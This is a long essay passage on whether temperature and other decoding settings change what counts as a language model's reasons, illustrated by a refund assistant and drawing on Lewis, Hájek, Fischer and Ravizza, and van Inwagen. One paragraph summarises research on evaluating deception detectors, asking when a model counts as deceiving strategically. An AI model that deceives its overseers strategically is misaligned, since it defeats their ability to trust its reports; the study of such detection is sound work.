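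Chatzi and colleagues used shared draws to look for bias. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate fictional census records at T = 0.8, and the men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The claim that a particular fictional man would have earned less depends on the disputed choice of sampler, but the average change does not.

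To study the side effects of editing a model, Ravfogel and colleagues altered GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They recovered noise from sentences the original model had written about the museum in Paris, then regenerated the sentences with the edited model and that noise. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and unrelated details changed too. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same approach to rewrite students' work while keeping it close to the original, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses it to examine what an AI agent would have done if its user had given a different instruction.

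Shared noise keeps two texts similar only for a while. In one of Chatzi and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses her treasure and her crew's love. They then kept the noise but changed her name to Maeve, which should have been irrelevant. The new story began almost identically, but the name change led to a different ending, in which Maeve is reunited with a lost sweetheart.

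Deleting the sentence about the bereavement could alter a refund assistant's chain of thought even if the bereavement itself had no influence. An operator could check for this by replacing the sentence with various neutral ones, keeping the same random draws, and counting how often the answer still changes.

### Causes that leave the outcome to chance

Philosophers faced the same problem with events that the laws of nature leave to chance. David Lewis had analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, and in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) he extended the analysis to chancy events. On his account, a cause need not guarantee its effect, as long as the effect would have been much less probable without it. Lewis measures the drop in probability as a ratio, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 10%.

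Lewis's example is a bomb connected to a randomiser. If the bomb goes off, connecting it caused the explosion, however low the chance was set, because an explosion would have been far less probable without the connection. Similarly, approval of the large-shift request had only a 37.8% chance at T = 1, but that is 56 times its chance without the bereavement. In the near-tie case the factor is only 1.1, so the bereavement doesn't qualify as a cause of the approval by Lewis's standard, even though approval was the more likely outcome.

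The same-draw figure for two tokens is one minus the reciprocal of this factor, so it depends on nothing else. An operator can therefore treat 9.5% and 98.2% as measures of how strongly the approval depended on the bereavement, without believing there is a fact about what each draw would have produced.

Lewis himself rejected such facts. He considers an event that had an 88% chance with its supposed cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. For him, this is definitely a case of causation, and only the effect was a matter of chance. A critic might say that there is a 97% probability that the event would not have happened otherwise, and so a 97% probability that this is a case of causation. Beckers's rerun method would also give 97%. Lewis replies that the critic assumes a hidden feature of the world that settles what would have happened, and he sees no good reason to believe in one.

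A language model may really have such a hidden feature, because the software can save its random numbers. The operator can then find out what this particular software would have answered. But as the dart example shows, the result may depend on the order in which the sampler lists the tokens, and that order has no bearing on whether the bereavement was the model's reason.

Lewis also describes a cause that makes its effect less likely. Someone throws a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch lowered the chance of the result but still caused it, through a chain of intermediate events. Suppose an item arrived broken, and reasoning about the damage would have led the assistant to approve 90% of the time. The bereavement makes the assistant reason about the customer's loss instead, which leads to approval 60% of the time.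 If a run reaches approval through that reasoning, Lewis's account can count the bereavement as a cause. Comparing approval rates would suggest the opposite, so the operator would also have to test the intermediate steps.

### "Would", "might" and "rather than"

Operators may want to say simply that the assistant would have refused without the bereavement. Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* argues that ordinary claims of this form are nearly always false. A 2007 blog post of the same title summarises the argument. If there is any chance that B would not happen given A, then B might not happen if A did. That contradicts the claim that B would happen if A did, so that claim is false.

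At T = 1, the assistant has a 0.7% chance of approving the large-shift request if the message doesn't mention the bereavement. By Hájek's argument, that chance makes it false that the assistant would have refused without the mention, however probable refusal was. A sampling cut-off can make that claim true. With top-p at 0.95, the sampler keeps "Approve" only when the message mentions the bereavement, so the assistant can't approve without the mention.

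Some philosophers resist Hájek's conclusion. Stefánsson (2017) proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, even where chance was involved and nobody could observe them. Hájek's *Contra counterfactism* opposes such views, which hold that there is an exact number of heads a coin would have produced if someone had tossed it a thousand times. An operator can avoid the dispute by saying that the chance of refusal would have been 99.3%.

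Another dispute is whether a reason can explain an output that it left improbable. Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis can't explain an outcome to which it gives a probability below one half, while Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey held that it can, as Sober (2020) recounts in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. On Hempel's view, the bereavement can't explain why the assistant approved the large-shift request, because refusal was still more likely.

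Hempel's threshold seems wrong for reason attributions. The near-tie approval passes it at 52.5%, even though the bereavement contributed only 5 points, while the large-shift approval, where it contributed 37 points, fails at 37.8%. With two possible answers, the threshold only identifies the one that greedy decoding would choose, not how much the bereavement contributed.

The threshold is more plausible for contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Sober argues that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why one outcome occurred rather than another only if it made the first more probable than the other. Lewis goes further and holds that a chance event can have a cause, but that nothing causes it to happen rather than not. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this sort of compromise untenable and argues that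 if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain why they occurred instead of the alternatives.

Whether the bereavement explains the refund assistant's approval depends largely on which two cases we compare. Suppose the assistant approves the large-shift request on one run and refuses the identical message on the next. The bereavement was present both times, so only the random draw can explain the difference. But if the customer asks why the assistant approved this request and refused an otherwise identical one without the bereavement, the bereavement is a good explanation, even though it left approval less likely than refusal.

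## Does any one decoding setting show what the model is really disposed to do?

At T = 1, the bereavement can explain why the assistant approved one late request for an expensive item and refused another, but under greedy decoding the assistant would have refused both. To get a single verdict, someone might look for one setting that shows what the model itself is disposed to do and treat results at other settings as distortions. Greedy decoding is a candidate because it seems to give the model's preferred answer. Sampling at T = 1 without cut-offs is another, because pretraining fits the probabilities at that temperature. A third is whatever setting the product uses, because that is the one customers encounter.

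### The top-scoring answer

When the whole answer is one token, greedy decoding picks the token that is most probable at every temperature. It doesn't reliably find the most probable answer when that answer can be worded several ways, as with the refusals that began with "Refuse", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", or when the answer follows a stretch of reasoning. On the question about the American actress, for example, greedy decoding led GPT-3.5 to an answer that was not the most common one under sampling. If the "preferred" answer is the one that most of the model's possible responses reach, a tester has to sample to find it.

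A single greedy run can also be a poor guide to how the model usually reasons. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to choose the better explanation of two observations, then compared their reaction times with the number of reasoning tokens that models wrote for the same 160 items, controlling for length. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation was 0.41 with one greedy run per item and 0.55 with the average of 25 runs at T = 1. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.23 with one greedy run per item and 0.32 with the average taken at T = 0.6.

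Arthur credits the improvement to decoding that lets a model explore several reasoning paths. But averaging 25 runs removes a lot of noise at any temperature, and the correlations for these two models took 18 or 19 runs to stabilize, so the comparison doesn't show that a single run at T = 1 is better than a single greedy run. It does suggest that the length of one greedy chain of thought is a poor guide to how much reasoning the model typically does on a question.

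### Why temperature zero is not repeatable

Greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, though people also favour it because it involves no random draw and so seems repeatable. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out.

Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a logit depends on sums of thousands of terms, and their order can still affect the last digits.

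Horace He's "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" (September 2025, on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines) concludes that the primary reason for nondeterminism is that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison 2025). It argues that the popular explanation, that a graphics chip performs many additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause. As Hydari and Iqbal explain the argument, the arithmetic routines generally give identical results each time they receive an input of the same shape. But a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the routines may split up their sums differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 32. The logits for one customer's message can therefore depend on how many other people sent messages at the same time. He's explanation applies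 to other kinds of processor as well.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs in the post's experiment produced 80 different outputs. When the routines added numbers in an order that didn't depend on the batch, every output matched. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which checks the generated tokens and rolls back where necessary, but only for requests that need to be repeatable. That would suit a shop that audits a small share of its refunds.

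Rounding changes a token only when the top two scores are very close. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against deterministic inference, gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", which one run continues with "eggs" and another with "butter". If rounding moves the refund assistant's margin by at most 0.01, it can't change a one-token answer with a margin of -0.1 or -5.

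Two runs of the same prompt are more likely to diverge when the chain of thought is long. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of coming out differently on a second run, a chain of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of diverging somewhere, and every token after that point is conditioned on different text. So a tester who compares one greedy run with the bereavement in the prompt to one without it should also rerun each prompt unchanged, to see how often the answer changes anyway.

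*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* attributes this variation to rounding and the arbitrary order of parallel operations, and proposes that unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for novelty and agency in artificial systems. The batch-size result makes that proposal harder to believe. If an engineer can remove the variation by changing how the server adds numbers, without altering the model's weights, then the variation is unlikely to belong to the model.

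Repeatability also wouldn't make one greedy text the correct one, because software packages could each produce the same greedy answer every time, yet produce different answers from one another. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the routine for attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, and the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026), who ran one distilled reasoning model in five software packages with the same weights, prompts and decoding. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points, partly because the packages have different defaults.

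*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) considers another approach, which is to train the model further to widen the gap between the top scores, so that rounding changes the top choice less often. This is a problem for studying the model's reasons, because the training changes the dispositions being measured. Widening the near-tie customer's margin from 0.1 to 1 would make the greedy approval more stable, but it would also raise the chance of approval at T = 1 from 52.5% to 73.1%.

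### Greedy loops

With reasoning models, greedy decoding may produce no answer. In a study of faster text generation, *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding*, Wu (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 179 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the 16,384-token limit without finishing on 36% to 38% of the problems. At T = 1 this almost never happened. One runaway response kept testing the same three values and rejecting them in the same words. Another tried a new, enormous number on every line. In Wu's main check of this model on 1,319 easier grade-school problems, every greedy response finished.

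It may seem odd that choosing the best-scoring token every time leads a model round in circles. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, offer two explanations, both of which depend on imperfect learning. In the first, a step that makes progress is hard to identify, while a step that goes back over old ground is easy. Suppose the training text goes back with probability p and otherwise takes one of n forward steps, and the model can't tell which forward step is right in which context. The training objective then leads it to these probabilities:

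going back: p

each forward step: (1 - p) / n

Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle with p = 0.3 and n = 5. The forward steps have 70% of the probability between them, but they split it just as the three refusals did. By this formula, each gets 14%, so greedy decoding goes back, which has 30%. That returns the model to much the same position, where it makes the same choice again. Sampling breaks this loop, but it doesn't help the model choose the right direction. In the basic version of the puzzle, accuracy stayed near chance at the higher temperatures they tested.

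The second explanation is that several next steps may be about equally good, and small errors in training tilt the model towards one of them. The tilt tends to recur in similar decisions, and greedy decoding turns it into the same choice every time, as it does with the small margin in the near-tie customer's case. Neither explanation gives much reason to say that the model prefers to repeat itself.

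Their tests of real models fit this account. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its responses to AIME problems, while a much smaller model trained on QwQ-32B's output looped in 30%. A perfect copy would have looped no more than the original. The small model also looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, so discarding unfinished greedy runs would bias the sample towards easy problems. Wu discards them, which is reasonable when measuring speed because endless repetition is unusually easy to predict, but would be a serious flaw in a study of reasons.

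A loop can also look like the effect of a consideration. If adding the sentence about the bereavement happens to send a long chain of thought into a loop, the assistant's output changes from "Refuse" to nothing. The sentence caused the change, but the bereavement didn't count for or against a refund.

Sampling reduces looping but doesn't always stop it. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3 models to two bits per weight, and the models often looped even at the recommended T = 0.6. When they detected loops and either accepted an earlier answer or switched to the uncompressed model, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from 17.2% to 74.2%. All of these looping results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models, so the rates for the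 largest models may be much lower.

### What training fits

Sampling at T = 1 has a better theoretical claim than greedy decoding. In pretraining, the model sees real text and pays a penalty of -log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave that token at T = 1. Suppose that in some context, 30% of the training texts continue with "Approve" and 70% with "Refuse". If q is the model's probability for "Approve", the average penalty is:

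-0.3 log q - 0.7 log(1 - q)

The training loss is lowest when the model's probability of approving is q = 0.3. A model that has learned the context perfectly will therefore approve 30% of the time at T = 1, matching the texts. At T = 0.5 it will approve 15.5% of the time, and under greedy decoding it will never approve. Researchers often treat the T = 1 probabilities as the model itself. Luo and Chen, for instance, define the model's distribution as the one at temperature one and give other temperatures a separate label.

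T = 1 is special only because of how the developers trained the model, not because of anything in the network itself. An engineer could halve every number in the final layer, which would halve every logit, and the altered model at T = 1 would behave exactly like the original at T = 2. Its greedy answers would stay the same. Whether T = 1 shows what the model is really disposed to do therefore depends on what the training was.

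Most assistants go through further training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring system rewards some of them, and the training makes rewarded responses more likely. The aim is no longer to match the frequencies in any body of text. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, with a strength usually written β. If the assistant gives a one-token answer and samples at T = 1 during training, the margin that best balances reward against penalty is:

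new margin = old margin + (reward for "Approve" - reward for "Refuse") / β

The near-tie customer without the bereavement has an old margin of -0.1. If approval earns one point more than refusal, the trained assistant approves 87% of the time at T = 1 when β = 0.5, and 99.995% of the time when β = 0.1. The starting model and the rewards are the same in both cases. How strongly the assistant seems to favor approval at T = 1 therefore depends partly on β, a technical choice about how far training may move it.

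Developers also choose the temperature for generating training responses, and it doesn't have to be 1. If training at T = 0.6 brings approvals to 90%, the margin is 0.6 × log 9 = 1.32, and at T = 1 the assistant approves only 79% of the time. Training would then have rewarded the behaviour at T = 0.6. Similarly, if top-p removes a token throughout training, the model never receives a reward or penalty for choosing it, and sampling without cut-offs may bring out responses that never came up in training. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says when to leave temperature and top-p out of a request but doesn't give the training temperature. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell which setting matches the behaviour that training rewarded.

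Even developers may not train on quite the distribution they intend. In "on-policy" training, the model being updated is meant to generate the responses it trains on. But the software that generates responses and the software that computes updates can round differently, giving slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that this gap had silently made such training off-policy, and that later work involving a project called slime closed it by extending the batch-independent arithmetic to training.

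Sampling at T = 1 gives good evidence of what a model learned from text if the model has only been pretrained. For a model later trained with reinforcement learning, it gives good evidence of the behaviour that earned rewards only if the developers also sampled at T = 1 without cut-offs during that training.

### The setting that users meet

Someone who wants to know how a shop's assistant treats bereaved customers should test it with the settings the shop uses. For many commercial models, the shop has little control over the decoding settings. The limits below come from OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's instructions for moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Arthur reports the recommended temperatures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b.

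| Model | Temperature and cut-offs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers must leave out temperature and top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The same, unless reasoning is off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Developers can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | The model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | T = 1 or top-p = 0.99, but not both; no top-k |
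| Qwen3 when reasoning | Developer recommends T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Developer recommends T = 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Developer recommends T = 1 |

Settings that a model ignores can mislead a careless tester. Claude Sonnet 5 still answers when someone sets the temperature to zero, but it doesn't decode greedily, so the tester may publish the result as greedy when it isn't. When a developer asked gpt-5-nano for T = 0.1, it returned an error message, which was less convenient but safer.

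OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities from GPT-6 models that are reasoning, so a tester has to estimate any effect on probabilities from repeated runs. Developers can still adjust the reasoning effort, which ranges from "low" to "max" on GPT-6.1 Sol and can change mid-conversation. Effort isn't part of the decoding rule, but it can change the reasoning that comes before the answer, so a tester who wants to reproduce the behavior customers see has to match it as well.

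The operator of an open-weight model can choose any decoding setting, whatever the provider recommends. Pipis and colleagues say that most providers recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't imply that the model's behaviour at T = 0.6 is more truly its own than its behaviour at T = 1.

The deployed setting gives the best evidence of what customers will experience while that setting lasts, but it is weaker evidence about the model. If a shop lowers its assistant's temperature, the bereavement has a larger effect in the near-tie case, even though what the model learned hasn't changed. Similarly, a glass doesn't become more fragile when its owner replaces a carpet with a stone floor. Its fragility includes what would happen on either floor, and a model's disposition includes what it would do at each setting.

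For a one-token answer, a tester can use the logits to calculate the probability of each answer at any temperature. If the assistant reasons first, the tester has to run it separately at each temperature of interest, which isn't possible if the model's provider has fixed the temperature.

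## Should a claim about a model's reasons name the decoding setting?

A tester who can't change an assistant's temperature can still report what it did at its existing setting. Whether the report needs to mention that setting depends on what a claim about the assistant's reasons describes. A tester might name the setting every time, never name it, attribute only reasons that hold across a range of settings, or refuse to attribute reasons to language models at all.

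Few philosophers have addressed this choice directly. Beckers and Derek Shiller discuss samplers, but neither sets out a rule for attributing reasons. Most of the other arguments were written about people or about minds in general, and applying them to temperature and refunds goes beyond what they originally covered.

### Naming the setting every time

A network produces only scores, and a decoding rule turns them into an output such as an approval. A claim about why the approval happened should therefore arguably identify both the network and the rule. Beckers defines a language model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, which depend on temperature and other parameters that the user chooses. Beckers adds that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs".

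Beckers makes this remark while introducing notation, not while arguing about reasons, but the arithmetic gives it some support. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every logit, so neither the logits nor the temperature alone determines the assistant's behaviour. Someone who knows that the bereavement shifts a margin by 4.5 must also know the temperature to say what difference it makes to customers.

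Someone who always names the setting would say that, under greedy decoding, the bereavement was decisive for the near-tie customer and made no difference to the large-shift customer's refusal, and that at T = 1 it added 5 percentage points to the first customer's chance of approval and 37 to the second's. These claims can all be true. Without the setting, "the bereavement was decisive" and "the bereavement hardly mattered" seem to contradict each other.

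An obvious objection to Beckers's wording is that it turns one agent into many. The Gemini model that Comșa and Shanahan tested accepted any temperature from 0 to 2, so a single set of weights would count as a different model at each temperature. If the operator lowered the temperature after a refusal and the customer then asked for the reason, the explanation would come from a different model than the one that refused.

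But a claim can name a condition without positing a new agent for each one. "Maya is short with customers when she's tired" is a claim about one person. Beckers also notes that the user's parameters could instead be variables within the causal model. One model's output would then depend on the message, the temperature and the random draw, and a claim about its reasons would include the temperature just as it includes the message.

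The comparison with tiredness is imperfect. Tiredness changes how Maya thinks, so she may fail to notice that a customer is upset. When the assistant gives a one-token answer, temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores. The comparison works better when the assistant reasons before answering, because temperature then affects the text it writes and later reads.

People also leave out conditions that everyone takes for granted. They say that water boils at 100°C, but mention air pressure when talking about a mountain. Likewise, staff at a shop with one assistant and one decoding setting can say that the assistant refused because the request was late. The omission matters when someone repeats the claim about another shop or about the model in general.

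Sometimes the person making the claim doesn't know the setting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from every model it tested, but 33 models rejected or ignored the request, so each of their responses was a single draw from whatever configuration the provider used. The paper marks these models in its records so that other researchers can exclude them from analyses that need a fixed setting. A claim about a model's reasons could include a similar note, such as "at the provider's default setting, on this date." This is less informative than a number, but readers would know not to assume greedy decoding.

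### Leaving the setting out

The opposite view is that reasons belong to the network's scores, or to the internal states that produce them, and that the sampler only reads them out. Derek Shiller defends a similar view in an essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Companies spend enormous sums training the network, while the sampler is a short script that a programmer can change without altering the network. The programmer could make the script choose the third most probable token every time, or let a focus group choose among the candidates. Shiller finds it strange to let such a script so strongly influence how we interpret what the system might think or feel.

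The log-odds scale suits this view because, for one-token answers, the bereavement's effect on that scale is 22.5 times as large in the large-shift case as in the near-tie case at every temperature above zero. So we could say, without naming a temperature, that the bereavement counts in favour of approval for both customers, and much more strongly for the customer in the large-shift case.

Greedy decoding seems to be a counterexample, because under it the bereavement changes only the near-tie answer. A defender can reply that greedy decoding masks the larger effect. In philosophy, masking a disposition means stopping it from showing without removing it. For example, a glass packed in foam survives a fall but is still fragile.

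Samplers can mask abilities. Roush and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models fix problems in real software, a task that takes tens to a few hundred commands and edits, where one malformed command can end the attempt. At T = 1, the choice of cut-off made little difference. At T = 2, two of the models solved none of the problems with top-p, with top-k or without any cut-off, but they solved 72% and 58% with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits are close to the highest. The weights were the same throughout, so the models presumably had the ability to fix software even when the sampler kept them from showing it.

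However, the comparison to a packed glass doesn't fit the near-tie case well, because greedy decoding there turns the bereavement's effect from a shift of 0.2 into a complete reversal instead of hiding it. The log-odds result can also fail when an answer can be worded in several ways.

When the assistant reasons at length, the sampler does more than passively read the network, because each token it picks becomes part of the text that the network processes next. A defender of the passive view might reply that the token is only a small part of what one step passes to another. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a network stores information about every earlier token and retrieves it at later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The sentence about the death can therefore still influence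 the answer directly, whatever the assistant writes in between. But the information stored about the assistant's own reasoning depends on which words the sampler chose.

A better reply is that the network's response to each possible text is fixed, though the sampler affects which texts arise. In the earlier example with two openings, operators who run the network at different temperatures can agree on how much the bereavement shifts the logits for the opening, and on the answer's margin after each opening. But they need the temperature to work out the effect on approvals. A customer who asks why the shop refused is asking about an output, which depends on the sampler as well as the network.

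Shiller also raises a doubt about finding reasons in the scores. Suppose a network trained mostly on libertarian texts and partly on socialist ones gives "theft" a high probability after "taxation is" and "just" a lower one, because both continuations occur in the texts. It can predict both groups without taking a side. Similarly, the bereavement might raise the logit of "Approve" only because helpful assistants in the training text tend to approve such requests. A shift in the logits would then show that the bereavement affected a prediction, but not that anything had treated it as a point in the customer's favour.

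In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a position between these two answers. They tend to think that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the model. They find strong evidence of representation. In one study they discuss, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, which it did with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether chatbots have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires.

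The claim that the assistant approved because of the bereavement falls on both sides of their division. It requires that the network represent the death and that this representation lead to an approval. If their view is extended in this way, a tester could establish the first part without mentioning temperature but would have to name the setting to establish the second.

Their main worry about chatbots is instability, since a small change in the prompt can change the behaviour a lot. They consider that each session might be a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind the varied behaviour. Both possibilities also arise for temperature, which is another source of instability. Each setting could count as a separate model, as in Beckers's remark, or there could be something stable behind all of them, as on the reading-out view.

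### Reasons that hold across a range

We usually expect a person's reasons to show up on more than one occasion. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the mechanism that produced an action responds to reasons. To test this, we hold the mechanism fixed, imagine that the person has different reasons, and consider whether the person would recognise them and sometimes act differently. A person fails the test if a compulsion would make them act the same way whatever the reasons against it.

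Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask for similar evidence before anyone says that a model is deceiving strategically. They imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in closely related scenarios in the same way, and warn that the facts about current models' beliefs and goals may not settle every case.

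Besides varying the situation, as these tests do, we could vary the decoding setting and call the bereavement a reason only if its effect persists across a range of settings. This would guard against mistaking an accident of configuration for a feature of the assistant. For example, we could require the bereavement to change the chance of approval by at least 10 percentage points at every setting in the range, counting a changed decision under greedy decoding as 100 points.

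| Range of settings | Near-tie case: is the bereavement a reason? | Large-shift case: is it a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy only | Yes | No |
| T = 0.3 to 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| T = 0.6 to 1 | No | Yes |
| T = 0.15 to 1 | No | No |

Every combination of verdicts is possible, so the choice of range needs a justification. One could use the settings that providers recommend, which according to Arthur usually fall between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models. With that range, the bereavement would be a reason only in the large-shift case. But providers choose these settings for aims such as avoiding loops, which have little to do with identifying reasons.

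Another option is to exclude settings at which the assistant can't do its job. We needn't judge a model's reasons by garbled text, just as we don't judge people's reasons by what they say under anaesthetic. This sets an upper limit on temperature, but the limit depends on the cut-off. In the software tests, T = 2 was far too high with top-p, but some models still solved most of the problems at that temperature with top-nσ. Excluding those settings also leaves a wide range of temperatures at which an assistant can write "Approve" or "Refuse" perfectly well, including both ends of every range in the table.

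The choice of setting could instead depend on the purpose of the claim. An audit of one shop would use that shop's temperature, while a claim about everyone who runs an open model might cover temperatures from 0.6 to 1. Both would still have to name the settings they cover, and a claim about a range would need more evidence than a claim about a single setting.

Fischer and Ravizza face a similar difficulty with people. They give no general rule for when two processes count as the same mechanism, and rely on our intuitions about particular cases. This matters here because their test holds the mechanism fixed. If the sampler is part of the mechanism, changing the temperature produces a different mechanism, whose behaviour isn't relevant to the original one. If the sampler is only part of the circumstances, behaviour at other temperatures is relevant. Their theory supports looking for patterns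 across cases, but it doesn't settle whether those cases should include other temperatures.

A tester can avoid choosing a temperature range by making a weaker claim. With two possible one-token answers and no cut-off, the bereavement makes approval more likely for both customers at every temperature above zero. The claim that it counted in favour of approval therefore holds far more widely than the claim that it made the difference. If the assistant can give more than two answers, or reason before answering, the tester would also have to check whether the bereavement raises or lowers the chance of approval.

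### Refusing to attribute reasons

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and regard it as its own. Such an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in both respects.

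Keshet argues that randomness in sampling makes a model's output less predictable without making it anyone's own act. This holds even though giving different answers to one prompt may look like choosing among alternatives. On this account, the same is true of reasoning models. A system may write several solutions and select the most common one without recognising any of them as a reason or endorsing the result.

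Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, but the paper also denies that reasons guide a model's outputs. If that is right, "the bereavement was the assistant's reason" is false in both refund cases and at every temperature. Someone who rejects all talk of a model's reasons could still say how much mentioning the bereavement raises the chance of approval, but causal claims like this one have to name the decoding setting.

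Sampling plays a small part in Keshet's argument. Keshet would say the same about greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, because the argument is that meaning and commitment are missing. Keshet also says that developers use sampling only after training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning.

Keshet considers an objection from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, on which freedom requires a mechanism that responds to reasons, not an absence of determinism. Keshet replies that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, so reasons don't. But both can govern the same behaviour. Nerve signals govern a shop assistant's behaviour, and the shop assistant may still respond to reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein respond similarly to the charge that models only match patterns, pointing out that human thinking also involves a great deal of pattern recognition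 and statistical learning. Keshet's stronger argument is that nothing in the model recognises the bereavement as a reason. Approval rates can't refute that, because a system that merely reacted to the word "died" could produce the same rates. Varying the message would help, for instance by mentioning that a phone battery died.

### Replaying a choice

The worry that chance excludes choice is much older than language models. Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will but finds it mysterious, imagines that Alice must decide whether to lie and that nothing in the past determines what she will do. God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her decision and lets it run again. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Van Inwagen suggests that as the replays accumulate, we become convinced that the next result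 is a matter of chance.

Resampling a language model carries out this replay experiment. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, lists three possible results: the proportion of one choice settles at a number strictly between 0 and 1, the choice is the same every time, or the proportion never settles. Sampling at a fixed temperature gives the first result, and greedy decoding gives the second, apart from numerical noise. The third can't happen if each run draws independently from the same probabilities.

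A thousand replays of the near-tie request with the bereavement would give about 525 approvals, much like Alice's record. Van Inwagen's experiment has no comparison group, but a tester can also replay the request without the bereavement. Approvals would then drop slightly in the near-tie case and almost to nothing in the large-shift case. Suppose that Alice lies in half of the replays when a friend's safety depends on the lie, and in almost none when it doesn't. The result of each replay may still be a matter of chance, but it would be strange to say that her friend's safety had nothing to do with her lying.

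Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* develops van Inwagen's argument with an example that resembles a sampler. Clara turns a key on a machine called the Randomizer, and a red or a white light comes on with equal probability. It may be up to her whether a light comes on, but not which one. Unknown to her, scientists have also put a Mini-randomizer in her head. When it works, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation so that she is equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. Shabo asks how an ordinary undetermined decision differs from these outcomes, and argues that defenders of free will have no good answer.

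The Mini-randomizer makes the options equally likely whatever Clara's reasons were, so it removes their influence. A sampler comes close to doing this only at extremely high temperatures. With only two possible answers, the bereavement adds 37 percentage points to the large-shift customer's chance of approval at T = 1 and about one point at T = 100.

Shabo also sets aside any influence Clara has over the initial probabilities, because the question is whether the final outcome is up to her. That makes sense for studying control, but a claim about reasons is largely about what influenced the probabilities. The replay argument could show that the assistant didn't control an approval at T = 1 without showing that the bereavement played no part in it.

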